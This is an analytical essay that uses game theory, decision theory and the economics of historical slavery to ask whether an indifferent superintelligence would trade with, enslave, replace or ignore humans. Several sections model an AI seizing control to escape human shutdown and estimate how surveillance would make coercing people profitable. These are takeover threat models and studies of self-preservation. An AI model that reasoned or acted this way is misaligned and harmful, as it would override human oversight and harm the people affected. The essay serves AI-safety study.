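# Would a superintelligent AI enslave humans, trade with them, or do neither?

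## The question and the choices open to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. One question in AI safety is whether such a system, if it had no concern for people, would gain more by cooperating with them or by dominating them, which means holding unchecked power over them. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have studied this question with tools their fields already used to analyze wars, markets and autocracies.

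A popular worry is that AI will enslave humans. The biophysicist Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, notes that many dystopias have AI ruling, destroying or enslaving humanity. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would have no use for slaves. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that almost no problem gets easier for a superintelligence when humans are involved. Stock also thinks AI has no need to enslave anyone, but because people already build its power plants and chip factories voluntarily.

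Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean "no use for slaves" as good news. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people did away with most horses once they had cars. Three claims therefore need to be kept separate: that humans would be useless as slaves, that the AI would not attack them, and that they would fare well. Humans who are useless as slaves may end up free or dead, and an AI that never attacks them might still take half of what they make or ruin their air without noticing.

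### Five options and one town

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works with an AI that makes paperclips and therefore wants zinc, which humans own. Put the zinc under a town, and suppose that the townspeople mine 100 tonnes of it a year. The AI could trade with them, tax them while leaving them otherwise free, enslave them, replace them with machines, or ignore them. With invented figures, in tonnes of zinc or their equivalent per year, the options might compare like this:

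| Option | What the AI gets | What happens to the townspeople |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 100 tonnes, for goods worth 80: a gain of 20 | They keep the town and receive goods worth 80 |
| Tax | 40 tonnes, less 5 for collection: a gain of 35 | They keep 60 tonnes and run their own lives, poorer |
| Enslave | 90 tonnes, less 50 for food and guards: a gain of 40 | They live at subsistence and work under compulsion |
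| Replace | 300 tonnes from machines that cost 100 to run: a gain of 200, after the expense of clearing the town | They die or lose their homes |
| Ignore | Nothing from this town | They keep all 100 tonnes, if nothing the AI does elsewhere harms them |

Small changes in the numbers reorder the list. If guards and food cost 60 instead of 50, slavery brings in 30, less than taxation. If the machines cost 290 a year to run, replacement brings in less than even honest trade. Most of the dispute about superintelligence and slavery is, in effect, about which numbers belong in the middle column.

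Thompson defines enslavement as holding a property right in someone's output without paying market compensation for it, and a heavy enough tax comes close to that. The difference is compulsion, since a taxed miner can give up mining and bake bread but a slave cannot. Taxation, slavery and replacement all involve expropriation, or taking what people own without payment, though replacement takes everything at once.

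Ignoring the town makes sense for an AI that could use its machines and attention more profitably elsewhere, but the town might still not survive. Thompson points out that an AI with no interest in human property could still do great harm as a by-product, and treats pollution as a form of theft, in which the environment is what gets stolen. For example, the AI's smelter upstream might poison the townspeople even if the AI never took their zinc.

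An AI could also change its choice over time. Stock describes a scenario, without expecting it to end this way, in which people willingly serve the AI for a century and come to depend on it for everything. The AI then switches itself off, waits for nearly all of them to die, and restarts with the machinery intact, having replaced them. An argument that covers only the first century therefore doesn't settle what the AI would do afterward.

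### Why the AI is indifferent, and why it still wants the zinc

The AI in this debate is indifferent to human welfare, so it treats people well only when doing so serves its goals. Thompson explicitly sets the weight it gives their welfare at zero. The question is hard in this case because the answer depends on what the AI stands to gain. An AI that cared about the townspeople would have a reason to spare them whatever their zinc was worth, and one that hated them would harm them even at a loss.

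A superintelligence that hates people is a less serious worry than one with the wrong goals. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell dismisses the film version, in which machines spontaneously turn evil, and locates the problem in machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people want. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* answers the fear of subjugation with a related argument, that natural selection gave humans and gorillas their taste for dominance but did not design AI. This may well answer the worry about an AI that enjoys ruling, but it doesn't address an AI that wants resources such as zinc.

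In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system could use that skill to count grains of sand. The thesis is about whether such a system is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

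Bostrom also claims that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, which he calls instrumental convergence. Acquiring resources is the clearest example, since matter and energy can be turned into computers, factories, backups or defences. An AI could use a great deal of them even for a modest goal. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count for as long as it had no better use for them. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to protect that planet.

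Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes a version of this. Tarsney assumes complete ignorance about what an agent wants, so its goals are treated as random, with no outcome favored over another. An aim counts as convergent if an agent with such goals would more likely than not pursue it. Power is convergent in this sense. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent aim can rank every set of options, so in many situations the result can't be used to predict what the agent will do. It is more predictive when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach, which is the situation people worry about with superintelligence.

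An agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) says that money would help with many goals but rules out robbing a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. An argument for catastrophe needs to show that advanced AI will lack such scruples, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Part of the evidence is a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that a model can state a scruple, but not that it would act on one when a great deal was at stake.

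An AI that is stipulated to be indifferent lacks those scruples from the start, so Thorstad's objection bears mainly on how likely such an AI is. Part of the objection still applies, though, because the usefulness of zinc does not settle how many resources the AI should use, or how much risk it should take, to get it.

How a superintelligence chooses is a matter of rationality, in a narrow sense. A rational agent chooses whatever best serves its own goals, given what it believes. It need not be kind, or even wise about which goals are worth having. Bostrom argues that an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but would turn on them at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them.

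### Two games

The AI's gain from an attack depends partly on what people do, and people's best choice depends on what they expect the AI to do. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists each side's options and what each side gets from every combination. The payoffs represent whatever a side cares about, so one side's may be paperclips and the other's human lives.

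The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model relations between humans and human-level AIs as a game with two players. In Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, to attack means to try to disempower the other side for good. For humans that includes switching the AI off or retraining it. To hold back is simply to make no such attempt and get on with one's own goals. With the AI's payoff first in each pair, their numbers are:

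| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have received 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

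As Salib and Goldstein say, the exact figures matter less than their order, which rests on three assumptions about war: a victorious attacker gains resources the loser would have used; fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, and more when both sides fight; and attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein think these assumptions are reasonable but allow that other games might fit, such as the stag hunt, or assurance game. It is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

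A single change to the table produces one. Suppose that conquering a peaceful opponent yields only 2,000, because the war wrecks much of what the winner hoped to take:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 2,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 2,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side's best reply is now to match the other's move, so mutual peace and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, and neither move is dominant. The AI's choice depends on how likely it thinks humans are to hold back. If it puts that probability at q, holding back is worth 3,000q on average and attacking is worth 2,000q + 1,000(1 − q), or 1,000 + 1,000q, so holding back is better if q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking is worth 1,000 + 4,000q, which is more than 3,000q for any q, so the AI would do better to attack however much it trusted humans.

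Which game applies therefore depends largely on whether the AI would gain more from defeating a passive humanity than from peace with it. Salib and Goldstein focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That makes it a sensible test for a remedy, but it is not evidence that humans and AIs would actually face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Repetition and patience

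Both tables describe a one-shot game, which the players play once. In a repeated game, they meet again, and each can respond to how the other treated it earlier. The discount factor, a number d between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain one period later is worth compared with the same gain now. An agent with d = 0.9 values 100 tonnes of zinc next year as much as 90 tonnes today.

A constant payoff v in every period, starting now, is worth v + dv + d²v + … in total. Call the sum S. From the second period on, the agent faces the same stream over again, one period late, so S = v + dS, which gives

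S = v/(1 − d).

Trading with the zinc town earns a profit of 20 tonnes a year, which is worth 40 tonnes to an agent with d = 0.5, 200 at d = 0.9 and 2,000 at d = 0.99.

Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two sides play the game in the first table every year, and each holds back until the other attacks, then attacks every year after that. If d is the weight a player gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, holding back is worth 3,000/(1 − d). Attacking is worth 5,000 now and 1,000 in every later year, or 5,000 + 1,000d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good whenever d is one half or more, so two moderately patient players can avoid attacking each other.

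However, the calculation assumes that the victim will still be around next year to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein define an attack as an attempt to remove the other side permanently, so the victim of a successful attack can't retaliate. Although repetition can discourage cheating on a zinc contract, it is much less clear that it can discourage conquest by a superintelligence.

### An AI that could lose and an AI that could not

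Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, and high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. Their argument is about the systems in between, for which all-out conflict is a gamble, since they think law can make a difference there.

Suppose an AI values peace at 3,000, victory at 5,000 and defeat at zero. An attack that succeeds with probability w has an expected value of 5,000w, which exceeds the value of peace only when w is above 0.6. An AI with an even chance of winning would therefore keep the peace, even if it cared nothing about people. If it were certain to win, it would attack unless fighting reduced the value of victory by more than 2,000.

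Thompson draws much the same line, but bases it on punishment. If a government can take back stolen zinc and then fine the thief or cut off its computing power, an indifferent AI will buy the zinc as long as it expects the government to act. The government will act only if it would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. If the AI can withstand any penalty, the threat won't deter it, and Thompson has to look for other reasons it might show restraint. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the harder view that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, since nobody could punish it for breaking them.

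Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes an AI whose takeover would always succeed. The AI earns a reward r in each period but risks being shut down by humans. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a one per cent risk of shutdown per period, staying under human control is worth about 50r. Seizing control is worth 99r minus any losses from the takeover, so the AI stays peaceful only if those losses exceed about 49r. A more patient AI is more dangerous because it places more value on the future rewards it would lose if shut down. With no risk of shutdown, staying under human control would be worth 100r and a takeover would never be worthwhile. This result depends on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover brings safety but no extra resources. An AI that also wanted more resources would have a further reason to seize control.

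Salib and Goldstein dispute that a superintelligence must be an AI that cannot lose, because humans may stay economically valuable to AIs long after AIs surpass them. This seems to confuse whether an AI would win with whether winning would be worthwhile. The value of living humans affects only whether winning would be worthwhile. A threat of punishment can restrain only an AI that might lose. An AI certain of winning could be restrained only by the damage it would suffer in the fighting or by the loss of what living people would go on producing.

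## What a master gains from forced labour

Some people say humans would make poor slaves, both because forced workers do bad work and are expensive to guard and because machines would do the work better than any human, forced or free. Historians can check only the claim about forced workers, so suppose for now that the AI has no machines that can mine zinc and needs the townspeople to do it.

Adam Smith made the best-known case that slavery is bad business in *Of the Different Progress of Opulence in Different Nations*, the third book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Slaves seem to cost only their keep, Smith wrote, but their work is "in the end the dearest of any". People who cannot own property have no interest except "to eat as much, and to labour as little as possible", so a master can get more work out of them only by violence. Smith contrasted them with sharecroppers, who keep half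 the harvest and therefore want it to be large.

Awkwardly for this view, Smith also reported that sugar plantations in the West Indies, where slaves did all the work, generally made higher profits than any other kind of farming known in Europe or America. He thought that people love to domineer, and so will choose slaves over free workers wherever the law allows it and the crop earns enough to cover the expense, as sugar and tobacco did but corn did not. If he was right, an indifferent AI would be less likely than a human planter to own slaves, since it has no pride to indulge. But the planters may have used slaves because slaves made them richer, and the AI could then have the same reason.

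### The master's condition

A master can do well out of workers who produce less than free ones, provided they also cost less. The economist Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that an owner will refuse to free slaves unless Pf − Ps is greater than Wf − Ws. P is what a worker produces, W is what the worker costs, and f and s stand for free and slave. The cost of a slave includes supervision as well as food. With those costs listed separately, enslavement beats hiring when

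output under force − subsistence − guarding − losses from sabotage and escape > output of free workers − wages.

In the zinc town, hiring the miners leaves the AI 20 of their 100 tonnes, and forcing them to work leaves it 40 of 90. The 50 tonnes that it costs to hold them might consist of 30 for subsistence, 15 for guarding and 5 for broken tools and runaways. Free miners produce 10 tonnes more but cost 30 more, so the AI does better with slaves. Other figures give other answers:

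| Situation | Output under force | Subsistence | Guarding | Sabotage and escape | Gain from slavery | Gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Expensive guarding | 90 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Careless work | 65 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Careless work, cheap surveillance | 65 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| Free wage of 50 | 90 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 50 |

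If the other figures in the first row stay the same, the master gains more from hiring than from slavery once guarding takes more than 35 tonnes, output under force falls below 70, or the free wage falls below 60.

The condition doesn't include the miners' losses. Under slavery the AI gains 20 tonnes, but the miners lose 50, going from 80 to 30. Of the 30-tonne difference, 10 are never mined and 20 are spent on guards or lost to sabotage and escapes. Domar makes the same point about abolition, which may benefit the nation without benefiting an individual owner. The waste therefore gives an indifferent AI no reason to avoid slavery.

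Domar focused mainly on the wage. Where good land is free, nobody will work for less than they could make on their own farm, so a landowner who hires has nothing left over. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can. His main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550. Then the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and many peasants left central Russia just when the state needed their labour to support the landholding soldiers who fought its wars. A hundred years later they were serfs, with no right to move.

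The evidence for the theory is mixed. Domar admitted that it did not explain why serfdom failed to return to England after the Black Death, when labour was suddenly scarce. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* (2017) tested the theory on serfdom in Bohemia. Across more than 11,000 villages in 1757, serfdom was harsher where there was more land per worker, according to a summary of the research in Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018).

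Domar's reasoning also implies that owning people becomes pointless where they are so numerous that wages fall to subsistence, because a free worker then costs little more than a slave and is less trouble. In Domar's words, "they become free provided they stay poor". An AI that owned all the land and let people compete for food might get cheap labour without enslaving anyone, but those people would still be badly off.

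### Pain, care and what the master can see

How much a forced worker produces depends on the job. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Fear can make someone carry more ore, but it also makes people anxious and therefore careless. As an example of this effect, Fenoaltea cites an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack fire their rifles. Rewards are therefore better for delicate work. At the silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Slaves did extract precious metal in the Colombian Chocó, where the work needed more care than strength, and masters there freed them at high rates.

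A master's gain also depends on how much a careless worker can ruin. Fenoaltea estimated that the farm property an American slave could easily damage, such as animals, equipment and buildings, was worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the investment in land and vines was at least as much as the price of the slave who tended them. Using whips to make people work was therefore riskier in a vineyard than in a cotton field.

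The same distinction may explain who could buy their freedom. The waste in the zinc town seems to leave room for a deal in which the miners give the AI 45 tonnes a year for their release and keep 55. That deal would fail if force got 120 tonnes out of them, more than they would ever mine by choice, because the AI would then make 70. Free miners producing 100 tonnes could match that only by living on 30, as they did when they were slaves. Ordinary plantation slaves could hardly ever buy themselves out. Fenoaltea found that two planters whom an earlier economist had cited as exceptions were almost certainly one man, John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and building firm with skilled slaves. McDonogh seems to have acted more out of charity than for profit, since he turned down $5,000 for a slave whom he had agreed to free for $600.

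Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, explains the use of rewards by how well the master can judge the work. A threat that succeeds is cheap, because the master never has to carry it out. But a master who cannot tell effort from idleness will sometimes whip the diligent and spare the idle. Suppose that effort costs a worker 8 units of discomfort, and that the master misjudges it with probability e. A diligent worker then suffers a punishment of size F with probability e, and an idle one with probability 1 − e. Working hard is worthwhile only if

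(1 − e)F − eF ≥ 8, or F ≥ 8/(1 − 2e).

If the master never errs, a threatened punishment of 8 is enough, and diligent workers never suffer it. If the master is wrong one time in ten, the punishment has to be 10, and diligent workers suffer it 10 per cent of the time. If the master is wrong four times in ten, it has to be 40, and diligent workers suffer it 40 per cent of the time. If the master's judgment is no better than a coin toss, no threat works.

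Punishments on that scale injure workers whom the master has paid to buy and train, so rewards become more attractive. Rewards also have to grow to make up for errors, and some Roman slaves received enough to become free and richer than senators. Dari-Mattiacci found in *Slavery and Information* (2013) that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves whose work was hard to observe were more likely to gain their freedom.

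### How much force to use

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who chooses how much force to buy. This amount, called "guns" and written g, covers anything that makes refusing the job worse, such as guards, confiscated papers or courts that side with the employer. A worker who could otherwise get ū by refusing the job gets only ū − g. The employer offers a wage for success and threatens a punishment for failure, and the worker then chooses an effort level, a, which is the probability that the work succeeds.

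Each extra unit of g lets the employer pay one unit less whenever the worker succeeds, so on average it saves a. The employer keeps adding force until one more unit would cost as much as it saves:

ηχ′(g) = a.

Here ηχ(g) is the total cost of force, η measures how expensive force is in general, and χ′(g) is the slope of χ. If χ(g) = g²/2, for example, then g = a/η. With a = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the employer uses 5 units of force. Halving η doubles that to 10 if effort stays the same. But effort also rises, which makes force even more valuable, because a worker who succeeds more often would otherwise collect more wages.

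In this model, people therefore work harder when coercion is easier, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's view that slaves do as little as possible. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion always lowers total welfare, because force is an inefficient way to move income from workers to employers. More productive employers use more force because they gain more when the work succeeds. Workers usually gain by joining a more productive firm in an ordinary labour market, but in this model they lose. If a superintelligence could get more value from an hour of human labour than any human employer could, it would have a stronger motive to use force.

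In the model, good alternatives protect workers because employers use less force on those who have them. Workers who could do well elsewhere are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and has fewer wage payments to save by coercion. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) applies a related idea to rebel armies. Able recruits have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so threats and tricks work only on the less able. Blattman uses this to help explain why some armed groups recruit children.

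Running away helps a forced worker less when they are likely to be coerced again elsewhere. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a runaway has a probability γ of ending up with another coercive employer, so escape is worth the free wage minus γG/(1 − γ), where G is the usual level of force. With a free wage of 60 and G = 5, escape is worth 55 if γ is 0.5 but only 15 if γ is 0.9. An AI that controlled every place a person could run to would push γ toward 1, lowering the value of escape further.

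The model also suggests an answer to Domar's puzzle about the Black Death. When labour is scarce, the goods workers produce sell for more, which encourages coercion, but runaways can also earn more, which discourages it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the effect on prices was probably the stronger one in Eastern Europe, where forced labour spread as populations fell.

### The American plantations

The American South provides much of the evidence against Smith. Economists have found that slavery there was profitable, although many historians once thought it was losing money by the 1840s and would soon have died out. *The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch, 2018) traces this research from a 1957 paper by Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, who treated the purchase of a slave as an investment and estimated its annual return. For men it was typically 4.5 to 6.5 per cent, and over 10 per cent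 on the best land. For women it was 7 to 8 per cent, because owners could also sell the women's children or put them to work. Other investments returned 6 to 8 per cent or less. Later research also found that slavery was profitable, and Sutch's best guess for the return across the South as a whole is 6 to 8 per cent.

Masters could gain a lot from slavery even when slaves earned their buyers only an ordinary rate of return. Domar and Sutch both explain that the price of slaves adjusts to the income buyers expect. Suppose that a group of slaves yields 40 tonnes of zinc a year after costs, and that investors want 7 per cent. Ignoring births and deaths, they will pay 40/0.07, or about 571 tonnes. If the yield falls to 20, the price falls to about 286 and a new buyer still earns 7 per cent. Most of the gain goes to those who bred or captured the slaves, or who owned them before the price rose.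 An AI that seized the town would, like a captor, get the 40 tonnes a year without paying the 571, but it would bear the cost of the seizure.

*Time on the Cross* (1974), by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, attacked the traditional belief that slaves worked inefficiently. It used an index of total factor productivity, which compares output with all the main inputs together. The index can be written as Q/(LˣKʸTᶻ), where Q is output, L, K and T are labour, capital and land, and the exponents add up to one and reflect each input's share of the proceeds. If a northern farm scores 1.00, a farm that produces 19 per cent more from the same inputs scores 1.19, but one that produces 20 per cent more by using 20 per cent more of every input still scores 1.00.

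San José State University reproduces Fogel and Engerman's figure of 1.19 for the Old South in 1860. Dari-Mattiacci cites estimates that slaves were up to 70 per cent more productive than free workers. The gang system may be part of the reason. As the National Humanities Center describes it, planters divided cultivation into simple tasks, which field hands did in lockstep under an overseer or driver with a whip. A master could judge this work with few errors, so threats were easy to use.

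A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that the index is essentially a ratio of output to input and could not support the conclusions Fogel and Engerman drew from it. A high score might reflect longer hours, richer soil or a good harvest. *The Effect of the 1859 Crop Year Upon Relative Productivity* shows that adjusting for 1859's unusual yields removes much of the slave farms' advantage, though it leaves open which figures are more typical. New varieties of cotton also raised productivity. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, used records from 142 plantations to show that these varieties were the main reason daily cotton picking rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Econlib judges that the critics "at least dampened" Fogel and Engerman's bolder claims about efficiency.

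The dispute has limited bearing on the master's condition, because an owner can profit from slaves who are only as productive as free workers, or somewhat less so. The evidence that American owners did profit is much firmer than the evidence on efficiency. High output would not show that slavery was good for society either, because, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue, coercion can raise output while leaving people worse off overall. They use this point to explain why gang labour disappeared after the Civil War, which puzzled Fogel and Engerman because an efficient system should have survived. Once workers could refuse gang labour, planters would have had to pay them enough to make up for the strain, and the system was apparently not worth that much.

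Large slave systems also depended on a powerful state to catch runaways, enforce discipline and protect masters against rebellion, according to *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude*. The planters' own accounts therefore leave out part of the cost of keeping people enslaved. An AI with no state behind it would have to do all of this itself.

### Which costs a superintelligence would still bear

A superintelligence might need very few resources to police a town. Cameras and software could watch every miner at once and catch a damaged drill or a planned escape early. If guarding used up 1 tonne instead of 15, and other losses fell from 5 tonnes to 1, forced labour would beat hiring whenever it produced more than 52 tonnes, rather than 70. The AI could then profit from slaves who were little more than half as productive as free workers. Forced labour might therefore be worthwhile in many jobs that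 human masters left to free workers because slaves did them badly.

Dari-Mattiacci argues that how far masters can use punishment depends on how well they can monitor work, and that masters who can see less rely more on rewards. A superintelligence that judged effort almost perfectly would seldom have to carry out a threat, so its rule might look mild even though it relied on force. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer with perfect monitoring can dictate effort, and each unit of force then saves a full unit of pay whether or not the work succeeds. With η = 0.1, as before, the employer would use 10 units of force on the miners instead of 5, as long as there was still pay left to cut.

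Persuasion might further reduce the effort of controlling workers, since a miner whom the AI had convinced that the work was worthwhile would need little watching. If the miner understood the terms and gladly accepted low pay, this would not be slavery, just as people who choose to build power plants for AI today are not slaves. It would be much closer to slavery if the miner stayed only because the AI had lied about what lay outside the town.

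The AI would find it harder to save on food, because miners who get less than subsistence weaken or die. It would have to keep supplying the 30 tonnes for as long as it wanted them to work. Thompson similarly argues that a patient AI would leave people part of what they produce, because taking too much now reduces what it can take later.

The hardest problem for the AI might be knowledge that the miners keep to themselves. Suppose a miner works flat out in a poor seam but knows where a richer one lies. On camera the miner would look perfectly obedient, and the AI could not punish the silence unless it suspected there was something to tell. Research and invention raise the same difficulty, since an overseer can count the hours someone spends at a desk but not the ideas that person never bothered to work out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coerced workers invest too little in skills that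 would make them more valuable to their current employer, because greater productivity there brings more coercion, and too much in skills that would help them elsewhere.

A superintelligence might get around some of this by surveying the rock or learning to tell when people are withholding information, though it is hard to know how much that would help. Where these methods failed, the AI could still do as the Roman masters did and pay for results without giving up control. Suppose inventive work yields only 45 tonnes under threats alone. Subsistence, guarding and other losses take 32 even with cheap surveillance, leaving the AI 13, less than it would get by hiring. If bonuses worth 20 tonnes raised output to 80, it would keep 28, and slavery would again yield more than hiring. The workers would get 50 tonnes in food and bonuses, compared with 80 as free employees.

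The claim about coercion is therefore too weak to rule out slavery under a superintelligence. The claim is most convincing for work that depends on care, private knowledge or invention, but even there the AI might treat its slaves better instead of freeing them. Where the AI could easily observe the work, slavery would probably be more profitable for it than for human masters, as long as it wanted people to do the work. If humans would be useless as slaves, the main reason must be that the AI has no use for their labour, which would also remove one of its reasons for keeping them alive.

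## Whether a superintelligence would need human workers

Aristotle suggested in *Politics*, in the fourth century BC, that machines could make slavery pointless. If a shuttle could weave by itself and a plectrum play the lyre, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". But he added that a shuttle makes cloth, whereas a household slave helps the master live, much as a bed does, so a better loom would not replace the slave. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips needs no such personal service, so this qualification offers people little protection.

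In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. But Butler expected this dependence to last only until machines could reproduce themselves, and he thought people would help them reach that point because it was in people's own interest. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

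Butler's reasoning also has an earlier gap. He counted cattle and sheep among the animals people treat kindly, and added that machines, at least, could not eat us. But an owner who needs an animal has a reason to keep it alive and productive, which may take very little kindness.

### The efficiency argument

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that wants as much as possible of something humans supply. The matter, energy and space that humans take up would supply more of it in some other arrangement, which a superintelligence could find and build. The AI would therefore do better without humans.

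Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is an AI that loves symmetry. It would not need to keep humans for their roughly symmetrical bodies or the car wheels they make, because it could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make wheels faster. The two writers make the same argument about AIs that value art or truth. The AI company xAI planned to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity, on the theory that people would be safe because they produce truths and inspire curiosity. If such an AI cared only about the number of true statements, random arithmetic would give it an endless supply. If it preferred the kind of truths that people express, it could still find more efficient ways to produce them than keeping people.

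A preference about where something comes from is harder to satisfy with a substitute. A collector who wants a Vermeer will not accept a better painting by someone else, and an AI that wanted art by humans could not get it from a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that needed humans would have no reason to want the ones alive today, or to let them live as they like. It could clone or engineer the most productive ones and house them using as few resources as possible. Farmers who wanted eggs bred hens that laid faster and put them in factory farms, and the pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about the hens as well as the eggs.

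Another hope is that a superintelligence would value humans for their different points of view. If Anyone Builds It replies that a superintelligence could design AI minds that are far more varied than humans and cheaper to run. In chess, a person and a program together already play worse than the program alone, and doctors who use AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI does by itself. In both cases, though, the AI starts with most of the information it needs. People who know something the AI doesn't, such as a miner who knows where a rich seam lies, would still have something to add.

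Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, distinguishes three stages of automation in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Machines reach adequacy in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people. Farm machinery has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody ran them. Machines reach parity when removing them would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. The efficiency argument assumes supremacy in every kind of work that matters to the AI. It also assumes that the better worker always gets the job, which may not be true if the machines have something more valuable to do.

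### Food, electricity and land

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules. Spread over 86,400 seconds, that is 97 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. This makes people look very cheap to run, but they also eat when they are asleep, off duty or too young to work:

| What the figure includes | Watts per person at work |
|---|---|
| Food during working hours only | 97 |
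| Food for the whole day, with eight hours of work | 291 |
| The same, with twenty years of growth before forty years of work | 436 |
| Electricity that solar panels could make on the land that grows the food | about 8,700 |

The last row assumes that crops store about 1 per cent of the sunlight they receive and that solar panels turn about 20 per cent of it into electricity. An AI that replaced a field of wheat with solar panels would get roughly twenty times as much usable energy from the same land.

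An AI server with eight high-end chips can draw around 10,000 watts. It would have to do the thinking of about 23 people to match their energy efficiency, but of little more than one person to use land as efficiently. If a humanoid robot drew 500 watts and worked half as fast as a person, it would use 1,000 watt-hours to do an hour of human work. That is more than twice as much energy as the person would use, but the robot would need only about a ninth as much land.

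These figures leave out other needs, such as housing, heating and medicine for people, and factories, cooling and spare parts for machines. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee contrasts a prototype robot, which might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Adults alive today have also finished growing, so an AI that took them over would not have to spend resources raising them. Comparing energy use makes sense only for jobs a machine can do.

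Prices reflect some of these costs. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, puts the average Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. It cites a broker's estimate that the price would have to fall to 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing one worker for two years at 80,000 a year. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If that means half the output per hour, a robot running 20 hours a day does the work of 1.25 people on eight-hour shifts. At 400,000 yuan, it would pay for itself in four years, not counting electricity and repairs.

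But 80,000 yuan is the cost of employing a free worker. If an AI could hold someone by force for 30,000 a year, including food and guards, the same robot would save it only 37,500 a year and take almost eleven years to pay for itself. Robots could therefore become cheap enough to replace free workers well before they became cheap enough to replace slaves.

### While the AI still needs people

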